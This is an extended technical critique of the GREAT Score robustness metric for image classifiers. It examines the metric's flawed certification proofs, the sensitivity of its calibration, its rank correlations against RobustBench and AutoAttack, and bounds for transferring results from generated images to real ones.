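Even if the inequality held for image shifts, the conclusion would not follow, because the inequality concerns a single perturbation δ added to every generated image. The mean minimal perturbation is an average over perturbations chosen separately for each image, which is how attackers normally choose them.

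A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that fools a classifier on many images. If one such δ fooled the classifier on every generated image, the mean margin after adding it would be zero, and the inequality would give ‖δ‖ ≥ √(π/2) · m. The argument could therefore give at most a lower bound on the size of such a universal perturbation. That perturbation is at least as large as each image's minimal perturbation, and usually much larger, so a lower bound on its size gives no lower bound on the minimal perturbation.

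In the counterexample, the input has to increase to fool the classifier on class A and decrease to fool it on class B. A change of 0.01 is enough for each class separately, but no universal perturbation of any size works on both.

### The claim about single images has no proof at all

Li and colleagues write that their local estimate gives a certified radius for every generated sample, and later attribute this to their first theorem, whose statement and proof concern only the mean. To certify a single image by the CLEVER argument, they would have to divide its margin by a Lipschitz constant of the classifier near that image. When they introduce the margin in the proof, they say they follow the certificate's form "but ignoring the local Lipschitz constant". The factor √(2/π) introduced later limits the slope of an average over latent codes, which can change slowly even if the classifier is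 arbitrarily steep near every image.

### The same decisions can give almost any score

Multiplying all of a classifier's raw outputs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves every minimal perturbation unchanged. Both can still change the GREAT Score, because they can change the sigmoid or softmax confidences.

Take again the image with raw outputs of 5 for the correct class and 2 for the runner-up. Its local scores before and after such changes are:

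| Raw outputs of the top two classes | Local score with sigmoid | Local score with softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 0.14 | 1.13 |
| 50 and 20 (multiplied by 10) | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 and 0.2 (divided by 10) | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 and −1.5 (3.5 subtracted) | 0.80 | 1.13 |

All eight scores describe the same image and the same decision rule. A lower bound can depend on how the classifier is written, since some versions of a proof are looser than others, but every bound must be true, including the largest. If the theorem on single images held, multiplying the outputs by ten would be enough to prove that this image's minimal perturbation is at least 1.25.

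For every image that a classifier gets right, softmax gives the correct class a confidence close to 1 and the others close to 0 as the multiplier grows. The GREAT Score then approaches 1.253 times the classifier's clean accuracy on the images used.

That gives absurd results for undefended networks. If a network has zero accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of size 0.5, its minimal perturbation is at most 0.5 on every test image, and so is the mean. If it classifies 95% of those images correctly, multiplying its raw outputs by a large number raises its score on them to about 1.19. The same scaling makes the score exceed the true mean for any such network with clean accuracy above 40%. The theorem allows any generator, including one that reproduces the test images, so these real networks are counterexamples to the claim about the mean as well as the one about single images.

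### What the published comparisons can and cannot support

Li and colleagues checked 20 local scores against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but this check gives little support to the claim about single images. On the model they used, Rebuffi_extra, the attack's mean distance is 1.859, while no local score can exceed 1.253. Many arbitrary numbers between 0 and 1.253 would have passed the same test. Their comparison of mean scores with mean attack distances for all 17 models has a similar weakness, since it shows that the scores are below the attack distances but doesn't show that the formula ensures this.

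The paper's curves for local scores and AutoAttack are a better test, because if the scores are true lower bounds, the number of images scoring above a given perturbation size can't exceed the number that survive an attack of that size. However, the paper plots these curves only for one model's uncalibrated scores, which are low because the network's sigmoid outputs have small margins. The test would be more demanding for the calibrated scores, which are computed with an adjusted output temperature.

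The theorem still applies to calibrated scores because the adjusted outputs lie between 0 and 1. Calibration also keeps the classes in the same order, so the minimal perturbations are unchanged. Li and colleagues treat the larger calibrated scores as an improvement that brings the lower bound closer to the attack's distance.

They do not report the calibrated score of each image, but the mean is enough to work out how many must be above 0.5. Let s be the share of images with a local score above 0.5. Those images score at most 1.253 each, and the rest at most 0.5, so

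mean ≤ 1.253 · s + 0.5 · (1 − s), and therefore s ≥ (mean − 0.5) / 0.753.

For Rebuffi_extra the calibrated mean is 1.216, so s is at least 0.716/0.753, or 95.0%. If local scores were certified radii, at least 95.0% of the images would survive any attack of size 0.5. Only 87.2% survived AutoAttack at that size. So in a sample of 500, at least about 40 images have a "certified" radius above 0.5 and a known adversarial perturbation no larger than 0.5.

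The same calculation for all 17 models gives:

| Model | Calibrated score | Least share of images with a local score above 0.5 | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal_extra | 1.213 | 94.6% | 85.6% |
| Rebuffi_extra | 1.216 | 95.0% | 87.2% |
| Augustin2020Adversarial | 1.199 | 92.8% | 85.2% |
| Augustin_WRN_extra | 1.206 | 93.7% | 86.2% |
| Augustin_WRN | 1.206 | 93.7% | 86.4% |
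| Rebuffi_R18 | 1.210 | 94.3% | 87.6% |
| Rade | 1.200 | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Rebuffi_28_ddpm | 1.214 | 94.8% | 90.0% |
| Rebuffi_70_ddpm | 1.208 | 94.0% | 90.6% |
| Rony2019Decoupling | 1.101 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Wu2020Adversarial | 1.110 | 81.0% | 84.6% |
| Sehwag | 1.143 | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Sehwag_R18 | 1.135 | 84.3% | 88.6% |
| Gowal | 1.116 | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Rice2020Overfitting | 1.040 | 71.7% | 81.8% |
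| Engstrom2019Robustness | 1.020 | 69.0% | 82.2% |
| Ding2020MMA | 0.909 | 54.3% | 77.6% |

For the first ten models, the least possible share is higher than the accuracy under attack, which could not happen if the score were a certificate. The difference is only about three images in 500 for Rony2019Decoupling, but 3.4 to 9.0 percentage points for the other nine. This comparison assumes that the scores and the AutoAttack results come from the same 500 images, as they appear to. If the samples were separate, chance might explain the gap for Rony2019Decoupling and perhaps Rebuffi_70_ddpm, but it is unlikely to explain the gaps of six points or more.

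A stronger attack would lower the values in the last column, so it could only make the contradictions worse. The remaining seven models don't support the claim either, because the calculation gives the smallest share consistent with the mean, and the actual share may well be higher. The uncalibrated scores are too low for this test to detect a contradiction. Even the highest, 0.583, requires only 11% of images to have a local score above 0.5.

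The table refutes the claim about single images but does not by itself refute the claim about the mean. The mean score could still be below the mean minimal perturbation if local scores far above the minimal perturbation on some images were offset by scores far below it on others. All 17 calibrated scores are below the mean Carlini-Wagner distances in the NeurIPS version, although for Rice2020Overfitting the difference is only 0.057. The distances in the 2022 workshop version are much smaller, 0.55 to 0.65, and would put every calibrated score above the mean minimal perturbation if they came from the same models and images. The difference between the two sets of distances is unexplained, so the evidence about the mean is not conclusive.

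Another way to test the reasoning about the mean is to tighten the lemma's constant, which is twice as large as it needs to be for a function h with values between 0 and 1. Since h is never negative, the slope is steepest when h is 1 wherever u·ε is positive and 0 elsewhere, which for σ = 1 gives 1/√(2π), about 0.399. Using this constant in the proof doubles the supposed lower bound, so if the reasoning were sound, twice the calibrated score would be at most the mean minimal perturbation. For Rebuffi_extra, the doubled score is 2.432, while the mean attack distance is 1.859, and the doubled score exceeds the attack distance for all 17 models. As long as the attack succeeded on every image, those distances are upper bounds on the mean minimal perturbation, so the reasoning leads to false conclusions on the models Li and colleagues tested.

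### What the lemma does establish

Applied correctly, the lemma bounds the mean margin when every latent code shifts by the same vector w. If the mean margin is m before the shift, it is at least m − √(2/π) · ‖w‖ afterward. For Rebuffi_extra, whose uncalibrated score is 0.507, the mean margin therefore stays positive for any shift shorter than 0.507. This guarantee is modest, because the mean margin is positive whenever the classifier still gets some images right.

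The sharper form of the argument used in randomized smoothing gives a more useful statement about accuracy. If a classifier is right on a share a of the generated images, then after a shift of length ‖w‖ it is right on at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(a) − ‖w‖ ),

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With 95% accuracy and a shift of length 0.5, at least 87% of the new images are still classified correctly. This is a real guarantee against a small drift in what the generator produces. It does not protect against someone who alters the pixels of a finished image, and the distance is in units of the latent code, which have no fixed relation to distances between images.

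### A version that holds

To get a bound on image perturbations, one can add the Gaussian noise to the generated image instead of relying on the noise in its latent code. Let F_k(x) be the classifier's output for class k averaged over noisy copies of x, with noise of standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier answers with the class for which this average is highest. The difference between two of the original outputs always lies between −1 and 1, so the argument behind the lemma gives the difference between their averages a Lipschitz constant of √(2/π)/σ, this time per unit of image distance. If c is the correct class, the certified radius of x is

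σ · √(π/2) · ( F_c(x) − the largest other F_k(x) ),

or zero if that is negative. This is the local GREAT Score with smoothed outputs in place of the original ones, multiplied by σ. The constant √(π/2) is right for this quantity, and averaging the radii over generated images gives a valid lower bound on the smoothed classifier's mean minimal perturbation.

If the smoothed classifier takes a majority vote instead of averaging confidences, a bound on the mean becomes very cheap. Suppose a share p of the noisy copies of an image get the correct answer. All the other classes together get 1 − p, so the lead of the correct class is at least 2p − 1, and the minimal perturbation is at least σ · √(π/2) · (2p − 1). When p is below one half this is negative and still true, since a minimal perturbation cannot be less than zero. Averaging over the generator's images gives

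mean minimal perturbation ≥ 1.253 · σ · (2a − 1),

where a is the original classifier's accuracy on noisy generated images. One noisy copy of each image is enough to estimate a, so this takes one forward pass per image, like the GREAT Score.

In the counterexample with σ = 0.1, the classifier is right 54.0% of the time under noise, and the formula gives 0.00998. The smoothed classifier's threshold is still 0.5 and its true mean minimal perturbation is 0.01, so the bound is valid and nearly exact, though it is usually looser. With σ = 0.5 and 80% accuracy on 500 noisy images, the estimate is 0.376. Subtracting Hoeffding's allowance for sampling error leaves 0.307 with 95% confidence.

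Larger bounds require more computation. When p = 0.99, the standard smoothing radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33σ, while the formula that needs less computation gives only 1.23σ. To use the standard radius, an evaluator has to estimate p separately for each image. With 10,000 noisy copies of each of 500 images, that takes five million forward passes. At the speed Li and colleagues report for Rebuffi_extra, these would take about 53 hours on their graphics card, though running the noisy copies in large batches should reduce that time. AutoAttack would take about eight and a half hours on the same number of images. If each radius holds with 99.99% confidence, all 500 hold together with at least 95% confidence. A separate allowance is still needed for sampling images from the generator.

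The larger drawback is that these guarantees apply only to the smoothed classifier. Relying on them requires running the network on many noisy copies of the input for every decision, and networks trained without noise often become much less accurate when σ is large enough to give a useful radius. For a network with a known Lipschitz constant, dividing each margin by that constant and averaging the results would certify the network itself in one pass per image, but for most networks the provable constants are too large to help. An auditor of an online face-recognition service could still send it 500 noisy faces and compute the bound that takes less computation from its answers, but the result would apply to a majority vote over noisy copies of each photograph, not to the service as customers use it.

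## What agreement with attack-based rankings shows

A score that fails as a lower bound can still rank classifiers correctly, and someone choosing between models may need only the ranking. Li and colleagues compare their ranking with the order of robust accuracy under AutoAttack on the RobustBench leaderboard. For the 17 CIFAR-10 models, they report a rank correlation of 0.662, which rises to 0.897 after calibration. Ranking the same models by clean accuracy, which does not measure robustness, already gives a correlation of 0.863.

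### Five ImageNet models

Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings of the same n models. If d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings, and there are no ties, then

r = 1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) ).

The ImageNet comparison is small enough to work through by hand.

| Model | Robust accuracy on the leaderboard | GREAT Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trans1 | 38.14% | 0.504 |
| Trans2 | 34.96% | 0.443 |
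| LIBRARY | 29.22% | 0.449 |
| Fast | 26.24% | 0.273 |
| Trans3 | 25.32% | 0.275 |

The score swaps the second and third models, and also the fourth and fifth. Four models move by one place each, so Σd² = 4 and r = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Li and colleagues give this value in their text, but the caption of this table incorrectly gives 0.9. The caption also gives 0.872 for the agreement between the leaderboard and AutoAttack on generated images. That value is impossible for five models without ties, because r must then be a multiple of 0.1. The correct value is 0.6, as in the text.

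Li and colleagues describe the rank correlation of 0.8 as almost perfect alignment, which is too strong for five models. Of the 120 possible orderings, eight agree with the leaderboard at least this well, so a random ordering would do so about 7% of the time. The two swaps between the rankings depend on differences of 0.006 and 0.002, which are too small for 500 images to settle, so another sample could easily have given 0.9 or 1. The leaderboard also uses the L-infinity norm, while the score uses L2.

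### Seventeen CIFAR-10 models

The CIFAR-10 comparison has more models, and both rankings use L2. However, the reported correlation of 0.662 seems to come from real test images rather than generated ones. Li and colleagues list scores for 500 real test images in an appendix, and these give Σd² = 276 and r = 0.662. Their published scores on StyleGAN2 images give Σd² = 312 and r = 0.618.

The difference is small, but the correlation was supposed to show that generated images are good enough for ranking models. There may also be a copying error in one of the two columns, because Augustin_WRN_extra and Sehwag have identical scores on both sets of images (0.525 and 0.227 respectively), while the other 15 models all score higher on generated images.

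Augustin2020Adversarial accounts for over a third of the disagreement on generated images. It ranks second by GREAT Score and thirteenth on the leaderboard, which contributes 121 of the 312 in the sum of squared rank differences. The two other models from the same paper rank first and fourth by score, but seventh and fifth on the leaderboard. This again suggests that the disagreement comes from how confident a particular training method makes a network.

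With only 17 models, the correlations are also imprecise. The usual approximate 95% interval runs from 0.27 to 0.87 for a correlation of 0.662, and from 0.73 to 0.96 for 0.897. Even these intervals assume that the models are independent, although four of the 17 come from a single paper.

Li and colleagues answer that attack-based rankings don't agree perfectly with each other either. On 10,000 real test images, AutoAttack's rankings at perturbation sizes 0.3 and 0.7 have a correlation of 0.9485. When they ran AutoAttack on the generated images at the leaderboard's perturbation size of 0.5, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.730 with the leaderboard. They conclude that GREAT Score and AutoAttack are complementary and need not match.

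The first of these figures gives little support to Li and colleagues' argument, since 0.9485 is higher than any agreement they report for their score. The second is more relevant, though sampling noise probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Nine of the 17 models have accuracies between 84.6% and 87.6% on the generated images, and the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.6 points. Neither figure explains why the raw score agrees so poorly with AutoAttack when both use generated images. Li and colleagues report 0.369 for that comparison, and their table gives about 0.32.

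### Tuning the score against an attack

Calibration raises these correlations by changing how the classifier's raw outputs become confidences. Li and colleagues tried output temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.00001 and kept the one that brought the models' ranking by GREAT Score closest to their ranking by Carlini-Wagner distance on the generated images.

Calibration raises the score's correlation with the mean Carlini-Wagner distances from 0.38 to 0.77, and its correlation with the leaderboard to 0.897. Recomputing the second correlation from the published calibrated scores gives the same value to within rounding. Oddly, the calibrated score agrees better with the leaderboard than with the distances used to tune it, and the correlation between those distances and the leaderboard is only 0.75.

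Li and colleagues tuned and tested the score on the same 17 models. A single temperature leaves limited room for overfitting, but they also chose between four ways of turning raw outputs into confidences. Their best results for each were:

| Output layer | Correlation with the leaderboard | Correlation with AutoAttack on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, then softmax with temperature | 0.897 | 0.694 |
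| Sigmoid with temperature | 0.708 | 0.364 |
| Softmax, then sigmoid with temperature | −0.253 | −0.272 |
| Softmax with temperature | −0.502 | −0.533 |

They chose the first option because it gave the best result. The only results they show for this choice are the correlations in the table, so they seem to have selected the score partly for its agreement with the leaderboard and then compared it with that same leaderboard.

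None of the four output layers changes a classifier's answers or minimal perturbations, but the score's agreement with the leaderboard ranges from strong to clearly negative depending on which layer is used. The theorem behind the score covers all four, so it gives no reason to prefer the one that produces strong agreement. Choosing a layer for a new group of models would therefore require attack results, which could be used to rank the models directly.

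Results on one dataset don't settle which output layer to use on another. Softmax did worst on CIFAR-10, but Li and colleagues used it for ImageNet, where the correlation was 0.8. A convincing test would choose the output layer and temperature using some models and then measure the agreement on others.

### Scores by class

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) tries to calibrate the score without any attack. It also splits the score by class, because an average can hide a class on which a model does badly. The score for class k, Ω_k, is the mean local GREAT Score over the images of that class. The overall score is the average of the class scores, weighted by the number of images in each class. The paper describes the class scores as certified, but they have the same problem as the original score when used as lower bounds.

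Four measures summarize the differences between the K classes. In the formulas, Ω̄ is the mean of the class scores, and the last two columns show the values for two CIFAR-10 models.

| Measure | Formula | Augustin2020 | Wu2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness Disparity Index | max Ω_k − min Ω_k | 0.435 | 0.111 |
| Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient | Σᵢ Σⱼ \|Ωᵢ − Ωⱼ\| / (2K²Ω̄) | 0.142 | 0.194 |
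| Worst-Case Class Robustness | min Ω_k | 0.218 | 0.047 |
| Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score | Ω̄ − λ · (disparity index), with λ = 0.5 | 0.271 | 0.049 |

Augustin2020 has the largest gap between classes of all 17 models on the disparity index, and Wu2020 has the smallest. But Wu2020 is the more unequal of the two on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Wu2020's best class scores 3.4 times as much as its worst, compared with 3.0 times for Augustin2020, but the gap between those two classes is small because all of Wu2020's scores are low.

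One of Shah and colleagues' main conclusions, that more robust models treat classes less equally, depends on how inequality is measured. Across the 17 models, the overall score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the disparity index but −0.81 with the Gini coefficient, so models with higher scores tend to be more equal in relative terms. The disparity index probably rises with the score partly because a model with a mean score near 0.1 has little room for large gaps between classes.

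"Cat" is the weakest class in 13 of the 17 models and "dog" in the other four, while "automobile" is the strongest in ten. Shah and colleagues suggest that this comes from the images, since cats and dogs look alike. That is plausible, but every misclassified image scores zero, so cats would also come last if the models misclassified them more often without any attack. Shah and colleagues don't report each class's clean accuracy or accuracy under attack, which together would separate these explanations.

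They use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. With n images in each of K classes, all the class scores are within

√( π · ln(2K/δ) / (4n) )

of their true means with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten classes with 1,000 images each and δ = 0.05, this is ±0.069. The disparity index has twice the error, ±0.137, because it depends on two class scores.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and with 50 images per class the same formula gives bounds of ±0.408 for each class and ±0.816 for the disparity index. Shah and colleagues give a bound of about 0.35 for the index, which doesn't follow from their formula. They also report that two ImageNet models have a class with a score of 0.000, but the per-class bound would allow true means of up to about 0.41 for those classes.

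Shah and colleagues appear to have used real test images, although they write that they used GAN-generated samples. Each of their 17 uncalibrated CIFAR-10 scores is within 0.010 of the score that Li and colleagues list for real images, while some differ from the generated-image scores by 0.07 to 0.10. Their sample sizes also match the real datasets, since the CIFAR-10 test set has exactly 1,000 images per class and the ImageNet set they name has 50. If this inference is right, the GF-Score experiments did not test a generator. It would also suggest that the two suspicious entries in the earlier paper are errors in the generated-image column, because Shah and colleagues got 0.526 and 0.232 for those models.

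To avoid running attacks, they choose the temperature at which the scores agree best with the models' clean accuracy. They justify this by what they call a well-established link between clean accuracy and robustness, citing *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a 2019 paper by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues. In their introduction, however, they cite the same paper for a tension between the two.

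They report that this calibration raises the correlation with the leaderboard from 0.662 to 0.871 on CIFAR-10. But the calibrated scores in their appendix give a correlation of only 0.515, lower than without calibration. Rony2019 is sixteenth of 17 on the leaderboard but fourth by calibrated score. The listed scores don't maximize correlation with clean accuracy either. It is 0.71 with calibration and 0.83 without it, although the search included temperatures very close to the uncalibrated value of 1. Either the table or the reported 0.871 must be wrong.

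### Clean accuracy as a baseline

If clean accuracy can calibrate a robustness score, it is worth checking how well it ranks the models by itself. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, publish clean and robust accuracy for all 17 CIFAR-10 models and all five ImageNet models. The CIFAR-10 correlations with the leaderboard's robust accuracy are:

| Ranking of the 17 models | Rank correlation |
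|---|---|
| GREAT Score, calibrated on attack distances | 0.897 |
| Clean accuracy | 0.863 |
| Mean Carlini-Wagner distance on generated images | 0.75 |
| AutoAttack on generated images | 0.730 |
| GREAT Score on real test images | 0.662 |
| GREAT Score on generated images | 0.618 |
| GF-Score, calibrated (from the published scores) | 0.515 |

Clean accuracy agrees with the attack-based ranking much better than the uncalibrated GREAT Score does, and almost as well as the calibrated one. Adding the three newer models on the same leaderboard raises its correlation to 0.91. On ImageNet, it ranks the five models in the same order as robust accuracy, a correlation of 1. Clean accuracy needs only one forward pass per image, so it takes no more compute than the GREAT Score. It also doesn't use confidences, so it works on services that return only a label.

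The comparison somewhat favours clean accuracy. The leaderboard measures clean and robust accuracy on the same test images, and an image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly before the attack. The GREAT Score's prediction of the ranking is based on 500 images outside that test set.

Partial correlation gives a fairer test of whether the GREAT Score adds anything to clean accuracy. It measures how far the score's ranking still agrees with the attack-based ranking after removing what clean accuracy explains. For the raw score on generated images it is −0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with 17 models. For the calibrated score it is about 0.7, so that score seems to contain further information about robustness. Some of that information may come from the attack, since the calibration used attack distances for these same models.

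Calibration can also bring the score closer to clean accuracy. In the version Li and colleagues chose, softmax takes sigmoid outputs as its input, and these lie between 0 and 1. With ten classes and a temperature of 1, the largest possible confidence margin is 0.147, which gives a local score of 0.18. Their highest calibrated score, 1.216, requires a temperature of at most about 0.17. Lowering the temperature further brings the score closer to its limit of 1.253 times clean accuracy.

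The GF-Score results on ImageNet show this effect more directly. Shah and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.10 there and reported perfect agreement with the leaderboard.

| Model | Clean accuracy | 1.253 × clean accuracy | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salman_WRN50-2 | 68.46% | 0.858 | 0.800 |
| Salman_R50 | 64.02% | 0.802 | 0.730 |
| Engstrom2019 | 62.56% | 0.784 | 0.717 |
| Wong2020 | 55.62% | 0.697 | 0.591 |
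| Salman_R18 | 52.92% | 0.663 | 0.575 |

Each calibrated score is 85% to 93% of what it would be if it measured only clean accuracy. Clean accuracy alone ranks these models in the same order as the attacks do, so the score's perfect correlation with the attack-based ranking is not evidence that it detects robustness.

The low-temperature limit also makes the −0.502 for softmax on CIFAR-10 hard to explain. The search covered temperatures almost down to zero, where the softmax score ranks models by clean accuracy on the generated images. On real images, clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.44 with the Carlini-Wagner distances, which were the search's target. A ranking with a correlation of −0.502 with the leaderboard can have a correlation of at most about 0.19 with those distances. So either clean accuracy ranks the models quite differently on generated images than on real ones, or the search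 missed a better temperature.

### The missing models

Clean accuracy works this well only because every model in the comparison resisted some attacks. Li and colleagues left out models with zero robust accuracy to make the comparison meaningful. That is understandable for comparing good defences, but it removes the cases in which clean accuracy and robustness differ most.

On the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 list for L2, the excluded model is an undefended network with 94.78% clean accuracy. Adding it to the 17 other models lowers the correlation for clean accuracy from 0.863 to 0.604. On ImageNet, the undefended network has 76.52% clean accuracy, and adding it lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.143.

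Li and colleagues don't report a GREAT Score for either network, but the possible effect is easy to calculate. The correlation would rise from 0.897 to 0.91 if the calibrated score put the undefended CIFAR-10 network last, and fall to 0.60 if it put that network first. For the raw score on generated images, the correlation would be 0.68 in the first case and 0.36 in the second.

For ImageNet, there is reason to expect that the undefended network would not rank last by GREAT Score. To come last, it would need a score below 0.273, which requires a mean confidence margin below 0.218. If it classified generated images as accurately as real ones, its average margin on the images it got right would have to be below 0.285. Ordinary networks are usually much more confident than that. If the network came first, the correlation would drop from 0.8 to 0.03.

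The score uses only a model's outputs on unperturbed images, so it can distinguish an undefended network from a defended one only if their outputs on those images differ. Training against attacks often makes a network less confident, which would lower its score even though the training makes it more robust. Among models that all had such training, higher confidence may still go with greater robustness, which could explain the positive correlations that Li and colleagues found.

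Failed defences would be an even more useful test, because their developers believed they worked. A 2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard for L-infinity perturbations lists several. The model from *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (ICLR 2020) had 93.79% clean accuracy, higher than any other entry except the undefended network, but its robust accuracy was 0.26%. The model from *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (ICCV 2019) had 89.16% clean accuracy and 0.28% robust accuracy. A quick robustness score would be most useful for exposing models like these before anyone runs a strong attack, and a comparison limited to successful defences can't show whether the GREAT Score would do so.

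## From generated inputs to real ones

A mean over a generator's images describes only those images, even when the bound behind it is valid, but people use classifiers on real photographs. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) worked out how much the mean minimal perturbation can change between the generated and real distributions. They were interested in training, and asked whether generated training images make a classifier more robust on real ones.

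### The transfer bound

Take two images x and x′ with the same correct label, and suppose the perturbation δ′ makes the classifier wrong on x′. Then the perturbation (x′ − x) + δ′ makes it wrong on x, because it leads to the same point. Its size is at most ‖x − x′‖ + ‖δ′‖, so

Δ(x) ≤ Δ(x′) + ‖x − x′‖.

The same holds with x and x′ exchanged, so the size of the minimal perturbation differs between the two images by at most the distance between them. This argument works for any classifier but requires the images to have the same label, since a wrong answer for a cat may be right for a dog.

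Now pair every real cat with a generated cat. The mean minimal perturbations of the two groups differ by at most the average distance within the pairs. That is true of every pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance, and this smallest average is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups. (For continuous distributions, a pairing is a joint distribution whose two halves are the real and the generated images.) Averaging it over the classes, weighted by how common each class is, gives the class-conditional Wasserstein distance W, and

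| Ω_real(f) − Ω_gen(f) | ≤ W,

where the two Ω are the mean minimal perturbations over real and generated images. The class proportions must be the same on both sides. CIFAR-10 has ten equally large classes, so a generator with uniformly drawn labels meets this condition.

Suppose inputs are single numbers, the real cats are 0.1 and 0.5, and the generated cats are 0.2 and 0.9. Pairing 0.1 with 0.2 and 0.5 with 0.9 gives an average distance of 0.25, and the other pairing gives 0.55, so W is 0.25. If a classifier labels everything below 1.15 a cat, its mean minimal perturbation is 0.6 on the generated cats and 0.85 on the real ones, a difference of exactly W.

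Sehwag and colleagues prove that no limit smaller than W holds in general. For any classifier, moving each real image part of the way toward its nearest adversarial example produces a distribution whose mean is lower by exactly W. There is no particular reason to expect errors in that direction from a generator that learns to imitate photographs, so the actual difference may be much smaller than W.

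The same pairing also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. If the classifier labels a generated image correctly under every perturbation up to ε + t, and the image's real partner is at most t away, the classifier also labels the partner correctly under every perturbation up to ε. Robust accuracy on real images at ε is therefore at least the robust accuracy on generated images at ε + t, minus the share of pairs more than t apart.

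### Pixel distances are too large for the bound

The bound is useful only if W is smaller than the mean proven on generated images. The GREAT Score cannot exceed 1.253, and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed mean L2 perturbations of 1.08 to 1.94 for the 17 CIFAR-10 models. If W were 0.2, a proven mean of 1.2 on generated images would guarantee a mean of at least 1.0 on real ones, but a W of 2 would leave no guarantee.

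The obvious way to estimate W is to draw a sample of each kind of image and find the best pairing. On average this overestimates W, which is acceptable for a guarantee. But each generated image then gets a partner at least as far away as the nearest real image in the sample. Sehwag and colleagues report average distances of 8.96 to 10.10 between a synthetic image and its nearest real one for seven CIFAR-10 generators. They don't state the norm, but it is most likely L2 with pixel values from 0 to 1, since an L-infinity distance on that scale can't exceed 1, and an L1 distance of 9 would make the synthetic images near-copies of real ones. If so, the estimate of W can't be below about 9, and the bound is vacuous because a mean of 1.2 on generated images guarantees only a mean of at least −7.8 on real ones.

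The figure of 9 mostly reflects how thinly any finite sample covers the space of images. A new photograph would also be far from its nearest neighbour in the sample. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) shows that even a perfect generator, one that outputs real images from the dataset, has a large Wasserstein distance when the distance is computed from batches, and that a handful of blurry cluster centres has a smaller one. Choosing a generator by its estimated pixel distance would therefore favour blurry images over real ones.

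Adding more images would reduce the error very slowly. *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* (Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin, 2019) states that the error with N samples shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the space. For d = 3,072, halving the error takes 2^3072 times as many images, a number with 925 digits. Even if images effectively varied in only 30 directions, it would take about a billion times as many. *On the estimation of the Wasserstein distance in generative models* (2019) also reports that its full-batch experiments could not handle CIFAR images with simple measures of distance.

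The true W could therefore be far below 9, but nobody can currently show that it is below 1, and there is some reason to doubt that it is. If a share q of the real images lies at least a distance D from everything the generator can produce, every pairing of real and generated images has an average distance of at least q · D. For example, if a tenth of the real images lie at least 9 from everything the generator can produce, W is at least 0.9.

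### Comparing generators

Since W is out of reach, Sehwag and colleagues compare generators by how hard it is to tell their images from real ones under attack. Without an attack, this is too easy. A standard network they trained for the job was right 98.3% of the time for the best generator and at least 99.6% for the other six. They therefore let an attacker perturb each image by up to ε, and trained a new discriminator (a network that separates real from generated images) to resist this at each value of ε. As ε grows, its accuracy A(ε) falls toward 50%, and it falls sooner if the two distributions are close. Their measure, called ARC, is the area

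ARC = ∫ ( A(ε) − ½ ) dε.

The inequality W ≥ 4 · ARC provably holds for the best possible discriminator. The proof relies on the fact that if two paired images are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, where nothing distinguishes them. Because the inequality only bounds W from below, a large ARC would prove that a generator is far from the real data, but a small one wouldn't prove that it is close, so ARC can't fix the transfer bound.

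To see which generator was most useful, they adversarially trained a ten-class network on a million images from each and measured its robust accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test set. The table also shows two standard measures of generator quality, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, lower is better) and Inception Score (higher is better). Clean accuracy comes from separate networks trained without attacks.

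| Generator | Source of labels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ARC | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM (diffusion) | Classifier | 94.8% | 53.1% | 0.06 | 3.17 | 9.46 |
| StyleGAN | Generator | 91.2% | 45.0% | 0.32 | 2.92 | 10.24 |
| WGAN-ALP | Classifier | 92.3% | 43.5% | 1.09 | 12.96 | 8.34 |
| E2GAN | Classifier | 92.7% | 39.6% | 1.19 | 11.26 | 8.51 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | Generator | 87.4% | 33.7% | 1.30 | 4.30 | 9.17 |
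| NDA | Generator | 84.9% | 33.4% | 1.43 | 12.61 | 8.47 |
| DiffBigGAN | Generator | 86.7% | 32.4% | 1.55 | 4.61 | 9.16 |

ARC ranks all seven generators in the same order as robust accuracy, which a random ordering would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of doing. FID and the Inception Score both rank StyleGAN above DDPM and place WGAN-ALP too low. The network trained on DDPM images also had higher robust accuracy than one trained on the 50,000 real training images, which reached 48.7%. So robustness can carry over from generated images to real ones far better than the transfer bound guarantees.

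A generator can be an excellent source of training images and still produce images that are systematically easier to classify than real ones. An evaluator needs the same classifier to get the same score on both.

### The same attack on generated and real images

Li and colleagues list the robust accuracy of 17 CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack, with L2 perturbations of size 0.5, on the real test set (from RobustBench) and on 500 StyleGAN2 images. All 17 models do better on the generated images, by 4.9 to 14.2 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. The standard error of an accuracy on 500 images is about 1.6 points, so chance can't explain most of the difference.

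The size of the gap depends on what the models trained on.

| Models | Average on test images | Average on generated images | Reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained on extra data from outside CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 86.3% | 26–35% |
| Five trained partly on images from a diffusion model | 77.3% | 89.2% | 49–55% |
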